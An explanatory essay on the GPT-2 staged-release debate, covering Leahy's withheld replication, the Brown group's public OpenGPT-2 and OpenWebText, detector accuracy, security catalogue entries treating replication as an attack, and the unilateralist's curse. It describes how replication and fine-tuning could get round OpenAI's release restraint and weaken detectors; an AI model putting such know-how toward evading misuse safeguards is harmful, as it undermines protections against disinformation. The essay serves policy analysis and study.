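OpenAI contacted Leahy almost immediately. He spoke for about an hour with Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, who had worked on GPT-2, and Jack Clark, who co-wrote OpenAI's later report on the model's release. None of them accused him of anything. He learned that OpenAI had debated the decision internally much more than its announcement suggested. Clark told him about possible dangers of the model and a little about how governments and intelligence agencies work. Leahy came away with a lot to think about but was still not convinced that he should withhold his model.

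He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and the conversation changed his mind. On 13 June he published *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, announcing that he would not release the model. He now held some of his beliefs about GPT-2 less strongly but stood by most of the first essay. By his own account, the person who persuaded him was an outsider with no stake in GPT-2, though Solaiman and colleagues' statement that he changed his mind "after discussion with researchers" could suggest that it was OpenAI.

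### The argument from precedent

What persuaded Leahy was an argument about later models. The Alignment Newsletter, a regular digest of research on AI safety, summarised it soon afterwards. Put together with the parts of the essay that explain it, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. Sooner or later someone will build an AI system that really is dangerous to publish.
2. The people able to publish it will be in a hurry, because careers and market share go to those who are first.
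3. They will take time to evaluate the danger only if delay is already normal and other researchers do not ridicule or punish them for it.
4. Such a norm has to grow out of earlier cases, including cases in which the fears turn out to be wrong.
5. GPT-2 was one of these cases. If Leahy published, other researchers would learn that it was acceptable, "even celebrated", for a lone individual to override the reasonable safety concerns of others.

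By this argument, Leahy should withhold his model whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous. This differs from the arguments in his first essay, which were about the effects of one model. It may also explain why Shlegeris persuaded him and OpenAI's staff did not. Much of what Leahy reported of the first conversation concerned this model's dangers and OpenAI's own deliberations, and his view of whether GPT-2 was dangerous never changed much. After the tests, he wrote in his *Addendum* that the power of his model did not affect his main reasons for withholding it.

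The argument's weak point is the word "reasonable". If builders must respect every safety concern, however poorly grounded, any laboratory could keep a rival from publishing by announcing that it was worried. If they need respect only reasonable concerns, somebody has to decide which ones qualify, which reopens the dispute over GPT-2's actual dangers that the argument was supposed to avoid. Leahy's essay partly answers this. He asked researchers to respect concerns "even if they ultimately turn out to be wrong", and he wanted them to make postponement the usual practice so that there would be time for evaluation. A concern can justify a few months of delay without being correct. He did not propose how long a delay should be or who should end it.

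Rohin Shah, who commented on Leahy's essay in the Alignment Newsletter, agreed strongly with its main point. He did not know whether GPT-2 was dangerous, but thought the most important effect of OpenAI's decision was to start a discussion of safety norms where there had been none. In the same issue he discussed Grover, whose developers had also decided to publish their two smaller models and give the largest only to researchers who signed a form. Shah was glad that they were apparently cooperating with OpenAI, but wished they had explained their reasons more fully. He wrote that the field eventually needed norms for these decisions instead of always following whoever went first. The same criticism could apply to Leahy, whose decision supported the habit of deferring to OpenAI without helping anyone tell when a laboratory's caution is justified.

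The fourth step is also an empirical claim, for which Leahy had no evidence. Practice on harmless models might strengthen a norm, as he assumed, but it might also weaken the norm if researchers hold back several times for nothing and stop taking warnings seriously. Clark, who by then worked at the AI company Anthropic, returned to GPT-2 in a 2024 essay. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a passage from it in which Clark draws a comparison with financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right. Leahy's argument partly allows for bad timing, because it asks people to hold back even before the danger arrives. But starting earlier means more false alarms, which could weaken the norm.

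Varshney and colleagues were sceptical of self-restraint for a different reason. They quoted Kaiser and Moreno, who had asked whether anyone can be expected to set aside excitement about their own work and decide objectively in risky situations. Varshney and colleagues argued that the momentum of research is especially strong in AI, where groups of researchers compete on the same public rankings. Leahy's first announcement fits this description well, since by his own account he acted rashly and did not stop to test what he had. His reversal fits it less well because he did step back, though only after he had asked strangers to argue with him and one of them raised an argument he had not considered. On this evidence, a researcher's conscience is a weak safeguard, but pausing to let outsiders object can partly make up for that.

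### Was it only a gesture?

In the online discussion that followed, one critic pointed out that the decision had no practical effect because the model was worse than one anybody could already download.

Leahy largely agreed. Replying to a reader, he called his decision "mostly symbolic" and said he had made it to signal good faith. He thought somebody would one day succeed where he had failed, and he wanted cooperation to be the default by then. He also said that learning that the model was weak had at first inclined him to release it. With most of the safety worries gone, he thought he might as well put the file online, apologise and let history take its course.

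Leahy still saw a practical risk, suggesting in the *Addendum* that somebody could use his weights as a "shortcut" to a strong model. Continuing to train them with better settings could take less computing power than starting from random values. This is possible in principle, but the saving depends on what was wrong with the model. Leahy never found out, so the size of the risk is unknown. He claimed only that the effect of release would probably be more than zero.

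The stronger reply to the critic is that an example can influence people who notice it, even if it has no direct effect. People noticed this one, since the newsletter reported it and OpenAI mentioned it in its November report. But a builder gives up little by withholding a weak model, so the decision reveals little about what he would do with a strong one. Leahy gave up somewhat more than releasing the file, because he wrote that he was "very tempted" to keep improving the model but would refrain for now. If the faults had been as easy to fix as he then believed, this was a real sacrifice, since he would have been stopping just short of a full-strength GPT-2. He later failed to find the cause, which suggests that he was further away than he thought.

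Leahy published his own model after OpenAI released its full-size one in November. He described his as "inferior" in Ecosyste.ms' copy of his documentation. Publishing it was consistent with his argument against overriding another laboratory's concern while that laboratory still held it. Once OpenAI had released its model, that argument gave him little reason to keep withholding his.

### Status and attention

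The same critic had a less flattering explanation for the reversal. Leahy had expected indifference or hostility, but well-known researchers treated him with respect. In the critic's view, he would not have changed his mind without that attention, and if the same arguments had come with insults from an anonymous message board, he would have released the model out of spite. The critic added that the model's failure must have been embarrassing, and that an essay about principle was the most dignified way out.

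Parts of this fit Leahy's own account. He wrote that he had expected a hostile world of scepticism and competition, had not imagined people at OpenAI would want to talk to him, and was moved by their openness. The title of his second essay refers to trust.

The order of events counts against the simplest version of the theory, that attention from prestigious people was enough to change Leahy's mind. His hour with OpenAI's staff did not change it. Defenders also noted that he had given substantive answers to many comments, including some that were mostly sneers, and had promised to hear everyone out, which would be a poor way to seek the attention of a few prestigious people. Leahy replied to the suggestion that embarrassment motivated him by saying that he had linked to the admission of failure in the first paragraph of his second essay, and that the failure had made him more inclined to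 publish. Outsiders cannot check what he says about his motives.

The critic did not claim that status was the whole cause, and agreed that somebody probably still had to make the arguments. This milder claim is plausible and is hardly a criticism of Leahy, since most people listen better to those who are polite to them. It has no bearing on whether the argument from precedent is sound, but it matters to a laboratory that wants others to withhold their work. OpenAI had no power over Leahy, and its quick and friendly approach at least kept the conversation open until he heard an argument that persuaded him.

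### The public deadline

Another participant in the discussion objected that Leahy had issued a public ultimatum by announcing a release date and inviting the world to change his mind. The objector argued that a cooperative person would have written to OpenAI privately first, and suggested that Leahy could have e-mailed OpenAI, waited two or three days, and then warned that he would go public if he heard nothing for another two or three.

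A defender pointed out that publicity had produced the good outcome. Shlegeris persuaded Leahy and OpenAI's staff did not, so a private exchange with OpenAI would probably have ended in release. Shlegeris later confirmed that he would not have spoken to Leahy if the plan had been private. The objector replied that this was hindsight, since Leahy could not have known that a stranger would offer a better argument, and that a private approach would not have stopped him from going public later.

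The objector seems to be right about the order of the steps. Leahy could have spent a few days in private contact with OpenAI with little trouble and kept every later option, including the public appeal that brought in Shlegeris. OpenAI's help with testing could also have exposed the model's weakness before he announced that he had rebuilt GPT-2, which might have spared him the embarrassment. The defender is right that the public stage was worth having, because it let people outside both camps speak. Hearing from them helps guard against the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for an action to be taken too often when any one of several well-meaning parties can take it alone.

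Leahy planned to release the model unless someone persuaded him not to, and that default is harder to defend than the publicity. If Shlegeris had been busy that week, or had explained himself badly, the weights would have gone online on 1 July. Leahy could have asked for the same arguments and promised to keep the model private until he heard a good reason to publish.

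## The Brown University replication and its public release

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, called their full-size model OpenGPT-2 and put its weights online for anyone to download. PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of threats to AI systems, dates the release to 22 August 2019, ten weeks after Leahy decided to keep his own model private. OpenAI had published its 774-million-parameter model that month and was still withholding its largest model.

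### Starting from Grover's code

Gokaslan and Cohen, unlike Leahy, began with a training program that already worked. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* reports that they modified the public code of Grover, the news-writing model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, to match the way GPT-2 learns.

Grover trains on news articles split into fields, such as headline, author, date and body, so that a user can supply a headline and get a matching article. GPT-2 trains on plain running text. The largest Grover already had GPT-2's architecture and vocabulary, so the Brown group could keep most of Grover's code, including the parts that fit the model into a TPU's memory and divide the work among the cores. They also kept most of the settings, which Zellers and colleagues had already used for a complete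 training run at full size on an even larger collection of text.

Zellers and colleagues restricted access to the weights of the largest Grover model but published their training code. OpenAI had not published its training code, but it had published its tokeniser and its recipe for WebText, which anyone adapting Grover's code to train a general language model would want. Each release looked safe on its own because neither gave outsiders a full-size model to run. Someone who combined them needed little more than computing power and time to collect the text to train one.

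OpenAI could not have known in February that another team would publish a compatible training program within months. The Washington team could more easily have foreseen the combination, because it had adopted GPT-2's architecture and knew that OpenAI was withholding the model. It also had ordinary scientific reasons to publish its code, which other researchers could use to check its results. A rule against releasing anything that might help someone rebuild GPT-2 would have stopped much harmless research.

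### Building OpenWebText

The group had no such head start with WebText, OpenAI's unpublished training text, and made an imitation called OpenWebText. Their own account and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "openwebtext"* give the procedure:

1. They took links from a public archive of Reddit posts, keeping those with more than three up-votes. They dropped repeated links and links to files that were not web pages, shuffled the rest and divided them among several machines for download.
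2. They extracted the text of each page with Newspaper, a free program for separating an article from the menus and advertisements around it.
3. They ran fastText, Facebook's text classifier, to identify the language of each page, and discarded pages that were not in English.
4. They removed near-duplicates, meaning documents with a similarity above 0.5.
5. They removed documents of fewer than 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words.

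This left 8,013,769 documents and about 40 gigabytes of text, or some 5,000 characters per document.

The similarity in the fourth step depends on 5-grams, which are runs of five consecutive units of text, usually words:

similarity = 5-grams found in both documents ÷ 5-grams found in either

Suppose two websites carry the same 404-word news agency report, which contains 400 runs of five words. If one site adds 200 words of its own, its page has 600 runs, of which 400 also appear on the other page. The similarity is 400 ÷ 600 = 0.67, so the pages count as near-duplicates. If the site adds 500 words instead, the similarity is 400 ÷ 900 = 0.44 and both pages stay, even though the model will train on the agency report twice.

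Comparing every document with every other would take too long, since even the eight million that remained at the end form 32 trillion pairs. The group instead used locality-sensitive hashing, a family of methods for finding likely matches quickly. *WebText Background*, an explanation by the makers of the later dataset OpenWebText2, identifies the group's version as MinHash. A MinHash program assigns a random-looking number to every 5-gram and records the smallest number in each document. The smallest number in two documents combined is equally likely to belong to any of their 5-grams, and the documents have the same minimum exactly when that 5-gram is in both. The probability of a match therefore equals the similarity. The program repeats this with many numberings and closely compares only documents whose minimums often match.

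According to the dataset card, the group removed all documents above the threshold. They presumably kept one copy of each, because otherwise any widely reprinted article would have disappeared, but the wording is ambiguous.

| | WebText | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit links | At least three karma, up to December 2017 | More than three up-votes, up to December 2017 |
| Text extraction | Two programs | One program, Newspaper |
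| Language | English, by an undisclosed filter | English, by fastText |
| Near-duplicates | Undisclosed rules | Similarity above 0.5 |
| Length | 40 to 1,024 tokens in the published sample | At least 128 tokens |
| Documents | Slightly over 8 million | 8,013,769 |
| Volume | 40 gigabytes | About 40 gigabytes |

The difference in the Reddit threshold may just be loose wording. If the group meant their wording literally, they left out every link with exactly three points, which OpenAI kept. The minimum length differs more clearly, because OpenAI's sample includes documents less than a third as long as the shortest in OpenWebText. The two collections are close in size but could contain many different pages. Outsiders could estimate the overlap only by searching OpenWebText for the 260,000 documents in OpenAI's sample.

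### What became of the dataset

OpenAI released its full-size model less than three months after OpenGPT-2 appeared, and after that most people who wanted GPT-2 had little reason to use the imitation. OpenAI did not release WebText, so OpenWebText remained useful. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues deposited a 12.9-gigabyte compressed copy in the research archive Zenodo (*OpenWebText*, 2020), and Hugging Face hosts another.

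*Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (2022) searched OpenWebText to find out whether GPT-2 copies from its training text, because WebText, the text it was trained on, was unavailable. If GPT-2 copied a page that is in WebText but missing from OpenWebText, the search cannot find the source, so it probably undercounts the copying.

OpenWebText also had a successor, OpenWebText2. Its developers wanted links from after December 2017, pages in all languages, and public code for every stage. They could not obtain the original OpenWebText code, so they wrote their own, using other people's versions as a guide. Anyone who wanted to repeat the Brown group's work exactly therefore faced a milder form of the problem that the group had faced with OpenAI's work.

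The group did not own the web pages it had collected, so it waived only its rights in the packaging. It offered to remove material from the next release if a rights holder made a legitimate request. People who had already downloaded the collection would still have their copies, just as people who had downloaded published weights would.

### The $50,000 estimate

The group estimated that the cloud computing used to train OpenGPT-2 was worth about $50,000, but Google had supplied it free.

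The dollar figure does not show how much computing the group used, because the price of a TPU core varied so much. $50,000 would pay for 256 cores for about eight days at the $1 an hour per core that Karpathy's figures imply for OpenAI, or for 27 days at the 30 cents that Zellers and colleagues used. The estimate also leaves out the builders' time.

Analytics India Magazine claimed in its headline that the students had recreated GPT-2 "At A Fraction Of The Cost", and in the article referred to a few thousand dollars of cloud credits. Neither claim fits the $50,000 estimate reported in the same article. Karpathy later put the cost of OpenAI's own training run at about $43,000, so at market prices the Brown group's run was not cheaper.

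### How close the model came

The Brown group reported perplexities similar to OpenAI's on most of the tests they ran. No outside group seems to have published a comparison of OpenGPT-2 and OpenAI's full-size model under the same conditions, so the claim that they match rests on the Brown group's own measurements.

Such measurements depend on how the test is run. OpenAI's *Better language models* gives the full-size GPT-2 a perplexity of 18.34 on WikiText-2 and 35.76 on the Penn Treebank, while the comparison in Leahy's *Addendum* lists 18.67 and 36.51 for the same model. Preparing the test text differently can produce larger gaps. These collections contain artificial features, such as spaces before punctuation marks, and Radford and colleagues found that removing them improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. A modest difference between the two sets of scores could therefore come from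 the models or from how they were tested.

This uncertainty is far too small to put OpenGPT-2 in the same class as Leahy's model, whose perplexity on LAMBADA was more than twelve times OpenAI's. The Brown group also let others check its claim in a way that Leahy had not, because anyone who doubted the scores could download the weights and run the tests. Nobody seems to have published a contrary result, but this is weak evidence in the group's favour, since OpenAI's own release soon removed the main reason to check.

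Analytics India Magazine published a sample in which OpenGPT-2 continues an angry opening against recycling. The text is fluent and stays on the subject, but its reasons barely connect: recycling is about selling to customers who cannot afford to recycle, and it takes time, money and energy. A published sample is little evidence of typical quality, because people tend to publish the better samples.

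### The case for publishing

Gokaslan and Cohen argued that if two students new to language modelling could rebuild GPT-2, a great many others could too. They added that large language models were the best available way to detect machine-written text, and concluded that publishing their model was a reasonable first step against abuse. Cohen told the press that the release would let everyone discuss security and help researchers prepare.

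The claim about two inexperienced students needs some qualification. Besides relying on Grover's code, they had two Brown faculty members as co-authors, Stefanie Tellex and Ellie Pavlick, who works on natural language processing. It is unclear how much the two professors advised on the model, but a student elsewhere might have had nobody comparable to ask. Even so, many university departments and companies had people with at least as much experience.

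Their claim that others could replicate GPT-2 was therefore sound. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at Nvidia, had made a similar point when OpenAI announced the model. In VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*, she called OpenAI's approach counterproductive and said it would hurt researchers with few resources while doing little to stop malicious people from replicating GPT-2.

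But the number of groups able to build GPT-2 does not show whether any besides Brown's intended to publish it. If another group would have released a full-size model a week later, OpenGPT-2 made one available only a week sooner. If no other group was going to release one, the Brown group was responsible for its availability until OpenAI's release in November.

Other groups' actions in 2019 suggest that it was the second. Leahy was still keeping his model private. OpenAI recorded in its August timeline that Grover's developers had not released their large versions and that Hugging Face had decided against releasing a large GPT-2 model. OpenAI also knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and apparently none of them had put full-size weights online. Most of those who could publish were choosing not to, at least for the moment. Some might have changed their minds by the end of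 the year, and this evidence would not include a group working in secret.

The reasoning also has a flaw when several groups use it. Suppose five groups can each build the model, and none would publish it if it thought the decision was its own. If each concludes that publishing is harmless because the other four could do it, all five publish. Each was right that the others could publish, but the model became public only because each acted as if the others had already decided to.

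The people most able to rebuild GPT-2 also gained the least from a public copy. Solaiman and colleagues considered possible abusers with very different resources. State-sponsored groups could afford to train a model themselves. Curious or ideologically motivated people with few skills could not, and neither, probably, could many programmers capable of building a spam tool. Publishing the weights gave these people a model they had lacked.

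### Did the release do much harm?

A better defence of the release is that a public full-size model added little danger in August 2019. OpenAI had monitored forums where people organised disinformation and abuse. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but the people involved showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI saw no sign of anyone writing the code to do it. OpenAI warned that it could not observe highly skilled groups by watching forums, but those groups did not depend on the Brown weights.

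The 774-million-parameter model, which OpenAI had already published, was also nearly as persuasive as the full-size one. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain showed readers news stories that GPT-2 models had written from the opening of a real *New York Times* article. Readers found hand-picked stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66 per cent of the time. They found those from the two larger models credible around 75 per cent of the time, a rate statistically similar to that for the real articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, the full-size model generally did better than the 774-million one, but the gap was smaller than that between the 355- and 774-million models.

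The Brown group could have made this case without claiming that anyone else was about to publish. The argument would justify releasing GPT-2, but it would not support publishing a more dangerous model merely because others could build it.

### Whether a public model helps defenders

The group took its argument about detection from Zellers and colleagues, whose largest Grover model recognised text from Grover models with 92 per cent accuracy. Zellers and colleagues saw this as a reason to release large text generators, because the best detector of a model's writing seemed to be the model itself.

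OpenAI's later experiments partly contradict this. Solaiman and colleagues trained a detector from RoBERTa, a language model that is not designed to generate text and whose larger version has 356 million parameters. It identified text from the full-size GPT-2 with about 95 per cent accuracy, and RoBERTa consistently outperformed a GPT-2 detector of equal size. A defender could therefore build a detector without the full-size weights, given enough of the model's output to train on. OpenAI had published such output from all four of its models in May.

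The weights are more useful to defenders when an attacker alters the model. After OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its simpler detectors fell to 76 per cent. To prepare for such changes, researchers have to make them themselves, which requires a model they can train further. OpenGPT-2 may have been a fair substitute for GPT-2 in this work, because the Brown group had imitated both its size and its training data. According to Solaiman and colleagues, researchers at Facebook found that detectors transferred well between models of similar size trained on similar data, and much less well when the data differed.

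However, attackers could fine-tune the same weights, and a detector with 95 per cent accuracy still makes many errors. OpenAI measured accuracy on a set in which half the texts were machine-written. If only 100 out of 10,000 posts were machine-written, and the detector was wrong about 5 per cent of each kind, it would catch 95 of the machine-written posts and wrongly flag 495 written by people, so about five out of six accusations would be false. OpenAI expected platforms to keep relying on other signals, such as how quickly an account posts. The release probably helped researchers somewhat, but less than the group suggested when it called these models the most effective defence.

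### OpenAI's contact with the group

OpenAI had contacted Leahy quickly, but the Brown group tried several times to reach the GPT-2 authors and failed. It is unclear whether the group's messages mentioned a plan to publish. If they did, OpenAI missed a chance to ask for a delay. If they covered only technical details, the authors may not have known that an answer was urgent, and the group could have said that it intended to publish.

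A conversation with OpenAI might not have changed Gokaslan and Cohen's decision, since they had published a considered case for release and OpenAI's staff had not managed to persuade Leahy. But OpenAI depended on the voluntary restraint of outside researchers, so it had good reason to answer their letters.

In its November report, OpenAI neither condemned nor praised the release. Solaiman and colleagues described OpenGPT-2 as "a similar model to GPT-2" and noted that the group had published it partly to show that it could be done. They attributed OpenAI's confidence in releasing its full-size model to the scarcity of misuse, the beneficial uses they had seen, and what they had learned from partners and discussions. Their reasons did not include the fact that people could already download a similar model, although this must have reduced what OpenAI could gain by waiting.

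### The press

*Wired* reported the replication in August 2019 under the headline "OpenAI Said Its Code Was Risky. Two Grads Re-Created It Anyway". The headline conveys the challenge to OpenAI, but OpenAI was worried about the trained model rather than its code, and the two graduates reused Grover's code.

Analytics India Magazine gave the two researchers' ages, 23 and 24, and reported that they wanted to show that people outside rich laboratories could build such software. The article called the result a decent attempt, a more careful description than its headline. It also said that Google gives computing credits to academic institutions. Google's programme was open to individuals too, so more people could have done the same than the article's readers might suppose.

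### The security case studies

Computer security specialists later classified the episode as an attack on an AI system. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, took its entry from ATLAS, a catalogue of such attacks kept by MITRE, an American non-profit. According to the entry, a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have replicated GPT-2 and used it for harm before the security community was ready.

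The claim that anyone with enough skill and computing power could replicate GPT-2 is hard to dispute, because "enough" means whatever the job requires. The Brown replication took a few people at the university, a public training program, and computing worth about $50,000.

It is more doubtful that a newcomer could have replicated GPT-2 soon after OpenAI announced it in February. Gokaslan and Cohen succeeded six months later, using Grover's training code, which was not public in February. Someone who started at once would have had to write their own, as Leahy did, and Leahy's model performed worse than the smallest GPT-2. An expert team could surely have done better. But the Brown replication shows what a newcomer could do after Grover's code was released, and by then OpenAI had begun sharing its larger models with researchers studying misuse and detection.

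AVID also files the case under "model theft", but the Brown group did not copy OpenAI's weights or take anything else from its computers, so the usual protections against theft, such as guarding the file and watching who has access to it, would not have hindered them. PromptRiskDB's *GPT-2 Model Replication* classes the episode as an exercise, which fits better because the builders were researchers who announced what they had done.

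One countermeasure listed in PromptRiskDB is to publish less technical information about a model and its training data. If OpenAI had done this, the Brown group would have lacked instructions for building WebText and perhaps the details of the architecture, but other researchers could not have examined OpenAI's methods. OpenAI would also have had to keep the smallest model private, because releasing it disclosed the tokeniser and most of the design. OpenAI could not have prevented the group from obtaining a training program and settings once another laboratory had published its own, and these accounted for most of the difference between the Brown group's result and Leahy's.

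## Why one developer's restraint depends on every other developer

When the Brown group put OpenGPT-2 online in August 2019, anyone could download a full-size model, even though OpenAI, Leahy and Grover's developers were still holding back theirs. Models of a given size stay out of general circulation only while every group able to publish one holds back. OpenAI controlled only its own decision and could only hope to influence the other groups.

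### How small risks add up

Suppose that N groups can each publish a model, and that each does so with probability p, whatever the others do. One group holds back with probability 1 − p. The probability that all N hold back is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, so

probability of at least one release = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of five groups has a 10 per cent chance of publishing the model, the chance that all five withhold it is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance of at least one release. With ten groups, the chance of a release rises to 65 per cent, so the model will probably become public even though each group is 90 per cent likely to withhold it.

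The formula also shows how cautious each group must be for secrecy to last. For a 90 per cent chance that none of five groups publishes, each group's chance of publishing must be no higher than about 2 per cent. With ten groups, the limit is about 1 per cent.

These chances grow with the length of the period considered. If five groups each have a 2 per cent chance of publishing in any month, the chance that at least one publishes is about 10 per cent in the first month and 45 per cent over six months. The number of groups, N, can also grow, as it probably did in 2019 when Grover's training code became public.

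Real groups differ in how willing they are to publish. Suppose four groups each have a 1 per cent chance of publishing and a fifth has a 50 per cent chance. All five hold back with probability 0.99⁴ × 0.5 = 0.48, so the chance of a release is 52 per cent. If the four cautious groups became perfectly cautious, the chance of a release would fall only to 50 per cent. If the fifth group instead halved its own chance to 25 per cent, the chance of a release would fall to 28 per cent. A developer who wants a model to stay private therefore gains most by talking to whoever is keenest to publish. OpenAI did this in June 2019, when it contacted Leahy soon after he had announced a release date.

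### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses a simple mathematical model to show that harmful releases would happen too often even if every group cared only about the common good. A group might also publish out of vanity or carelessness.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" compares this problem to an auction. The bidder with the highest estimate of an item's value wins. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest one is probably too high, so the winner tends to overpay. Similarly, when several groups can each publish something, the most optimistic group determines whether it is published, and that group has probably overestimated the benefit.

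In the theory, an action has a true value to society, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Nobody knows this value, so each party estimates it, with its own random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero.

Take a true value of −1, and errors that follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The units are arbitrary, and the example means only that the harm is about as large as a typical error. A party acts wrongly if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. For five parties,

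1 − 0.84⁵ = 0.58,

so at least one acts 58 per cent of the time. With ten parties the figure is 82 per cent. No party in this example is biased, since each is as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful. The bias arises because a party that overestimates the harm merely holds back, which leaves the others free to act, while a party that underestimates it acts for everyone.

The table repeats the calculation for other true values. The last column multiplies the probability of a release by the harm it does.

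| True value | One party acts | At least one of five acts | Average loss with five parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | 0.42 |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 0.58 |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 0.22 |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.02 |

The loss is greatest for moderately harmful actions, because well-meaning people seldom do something plainly terrible and an almost harmless mistake does little damage. But how seldom they do something terrible depends on how large their errors of judgement are. If the standard deviation of those errors doubles from 1 to 2, the chance that at least one of five parties takes an action with a true value of −2 rises from 11 to 58 per cent. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) argues that the curse is worse for small chances of extreme harm, because people have little data about them and reach very different conclusions.

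One of the historical examples that Bostrom and colleagues give resembles the GPT-2 case. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept the secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite. Whether this did net harm is debatable. The harm is clearer in another example, in which a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

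### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues recommend what they call the principle of conformity. People who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways of doing this.

The parties can share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. If they share everything, they can act on their best joint estimate, in which individual errors largely cancel out. But they may not know who the other parties are, and sometimes the information they would have to share is what some of them want to keep secret.

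Parties that cannot communicate can each require a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it. A party's decision to act matters only when all the others hold back, so each should ask what the action is probably worth if its own estimate is the highest. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the thresholds for a case in which true values are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With two parties, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. The researchers doubt that people can make such calculations reliably in practice.

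The third way is to keep one's own opinion but let a common procedure decide, such as an existing law or a majority vote. If a vote is impossible, each party can imagine how one would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because only one person's errors would count, although nobody would adopt that rule. American microbiologists agreed on a common procedure in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 settled on safety guidelines.

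The next table applies several rules to five parties, using the same errors as before. Its two columns give the chance that a harmful release goes ahead and the chance that an equally beneficial one does.

| Rule | True value −1 | True value +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each party acts on its own estimate | 58% | over 99% |
| Each acts only if its estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| One chosen party decides | 16% | 84% |
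| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All pool their estimates and act on the average | 1% | 99% |
| Any party can veto | under 0.1% | 42% |

The last row shows the opposite of the unilateralist's curse. If everyone must agree, one overly pessimistic judgement is enough to block a release, and a beneficial release is blocked more often than it goes ahead. The argument that persuaded Leahy has the same problem if it is applied to every concern a laboratory raises. A majority vote protects against both harmful releases and the blocking of beneficial ones, but somebody has to organise it.

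### Objections to the theory

The calculations assume that the parties' errors are independent, but people who read the same announcement and work in the same field are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If half the variance of the errors is common to all five parties, the chance of a harmful release in the worked example falls from 58 to about 41 per cent. If they all make the same error, they behave like one party and the chance is 16 per cent. Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also weaken the remedies, because a vote can't correct a mistake that all the voters share.

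A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay critical of the theory, describes a population in which 90 per cent take their opinion from the same guru. Anyone who acts against the guru's view appears to defy the majority. Yet if the other 10 per cent follow many different teachers and all think the guru is wrong, their agreement may be better evidence, because they reached it separately. The commenter proposes that people form opinions independently but combine many people's judgements before acting. This is close to what Bostrom and colleagues recommend, and it requires people to voice disagreement freely even while they comply.

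The essay itself objects that people who defied their contemporaries have often done great good. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm. Dissenters already face lost funding, lawsuits or worse, and a general rule of conformity would add to that pressure. The essay concludes that those who want someone to hold back should argue from specific harms.

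Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of the history favors independent action. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most people with access to them presumably thought a leak would be wrong. They reply that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included outsiders. They add that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the unilateralist's curse brought them closer to the right amount.

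The last reply depends on the field, and conditions in AI favour the theory. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) describes very strong norms of openness among machine learning researchers, who freely shared their data, algorithms, models and papers. A researcher who published in 2019 was following custom, so there was little pressure against publication for the curse to offset. The essay's demand for specific harms is still fair, because the theory predicts how often people will publish something harmful, not whether GPT-2 was harmful.

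Deference can also preserve the first mover's mistake. If every group adopts the judgement of the laboratory that spoke first, the result is the "one chosen party decides" row of the table, with the party chosen by speed. That laboratory may have other motives for secrecy. The Partnership on AI, whose members include AI companies and academic and civil society groups, has published guidance for researchers on this. *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* warns that a company may present an overly restrictive release policy as social responsibility when its real purpose is to protect its intellectual property. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to existing institutions may mean deferring to biased ones. A vote or an outside panel would reduce this danger, and an end date would limit the damage from a mistake.

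Armstrong accepts the theory but thinks society already manages the curse in many areas. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. He thinks individuals need to worry about the curse when such safeguards are missing, as with extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He expected future AI to combine all three, though he did not think the AI of 2016 did. GPT-2 was new and largely unregulated, but few people thought it could cause a catastrophe. Still, its release had no later safeguard like a drug trial, because published weights cannot be recalled.

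### How well the theory fits 2019

In August 2019, OpenAI reported that it knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It noted, under the heading "Coordination is difficult, but possible", that nobody had yet publicly released a model with 1.558 billion parameters. The Brown group released one that same month.

The real N in the formula is unknown and may not be five, because OpenAI knew only of the groups it had spoken to and could learn little about the progress of other people's replications. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had counted the Brown group. The value of p is uncertain too, since one release among about six groups suggests a chance of one in six for each, but a single event is compatible with much lower and much higher figures.

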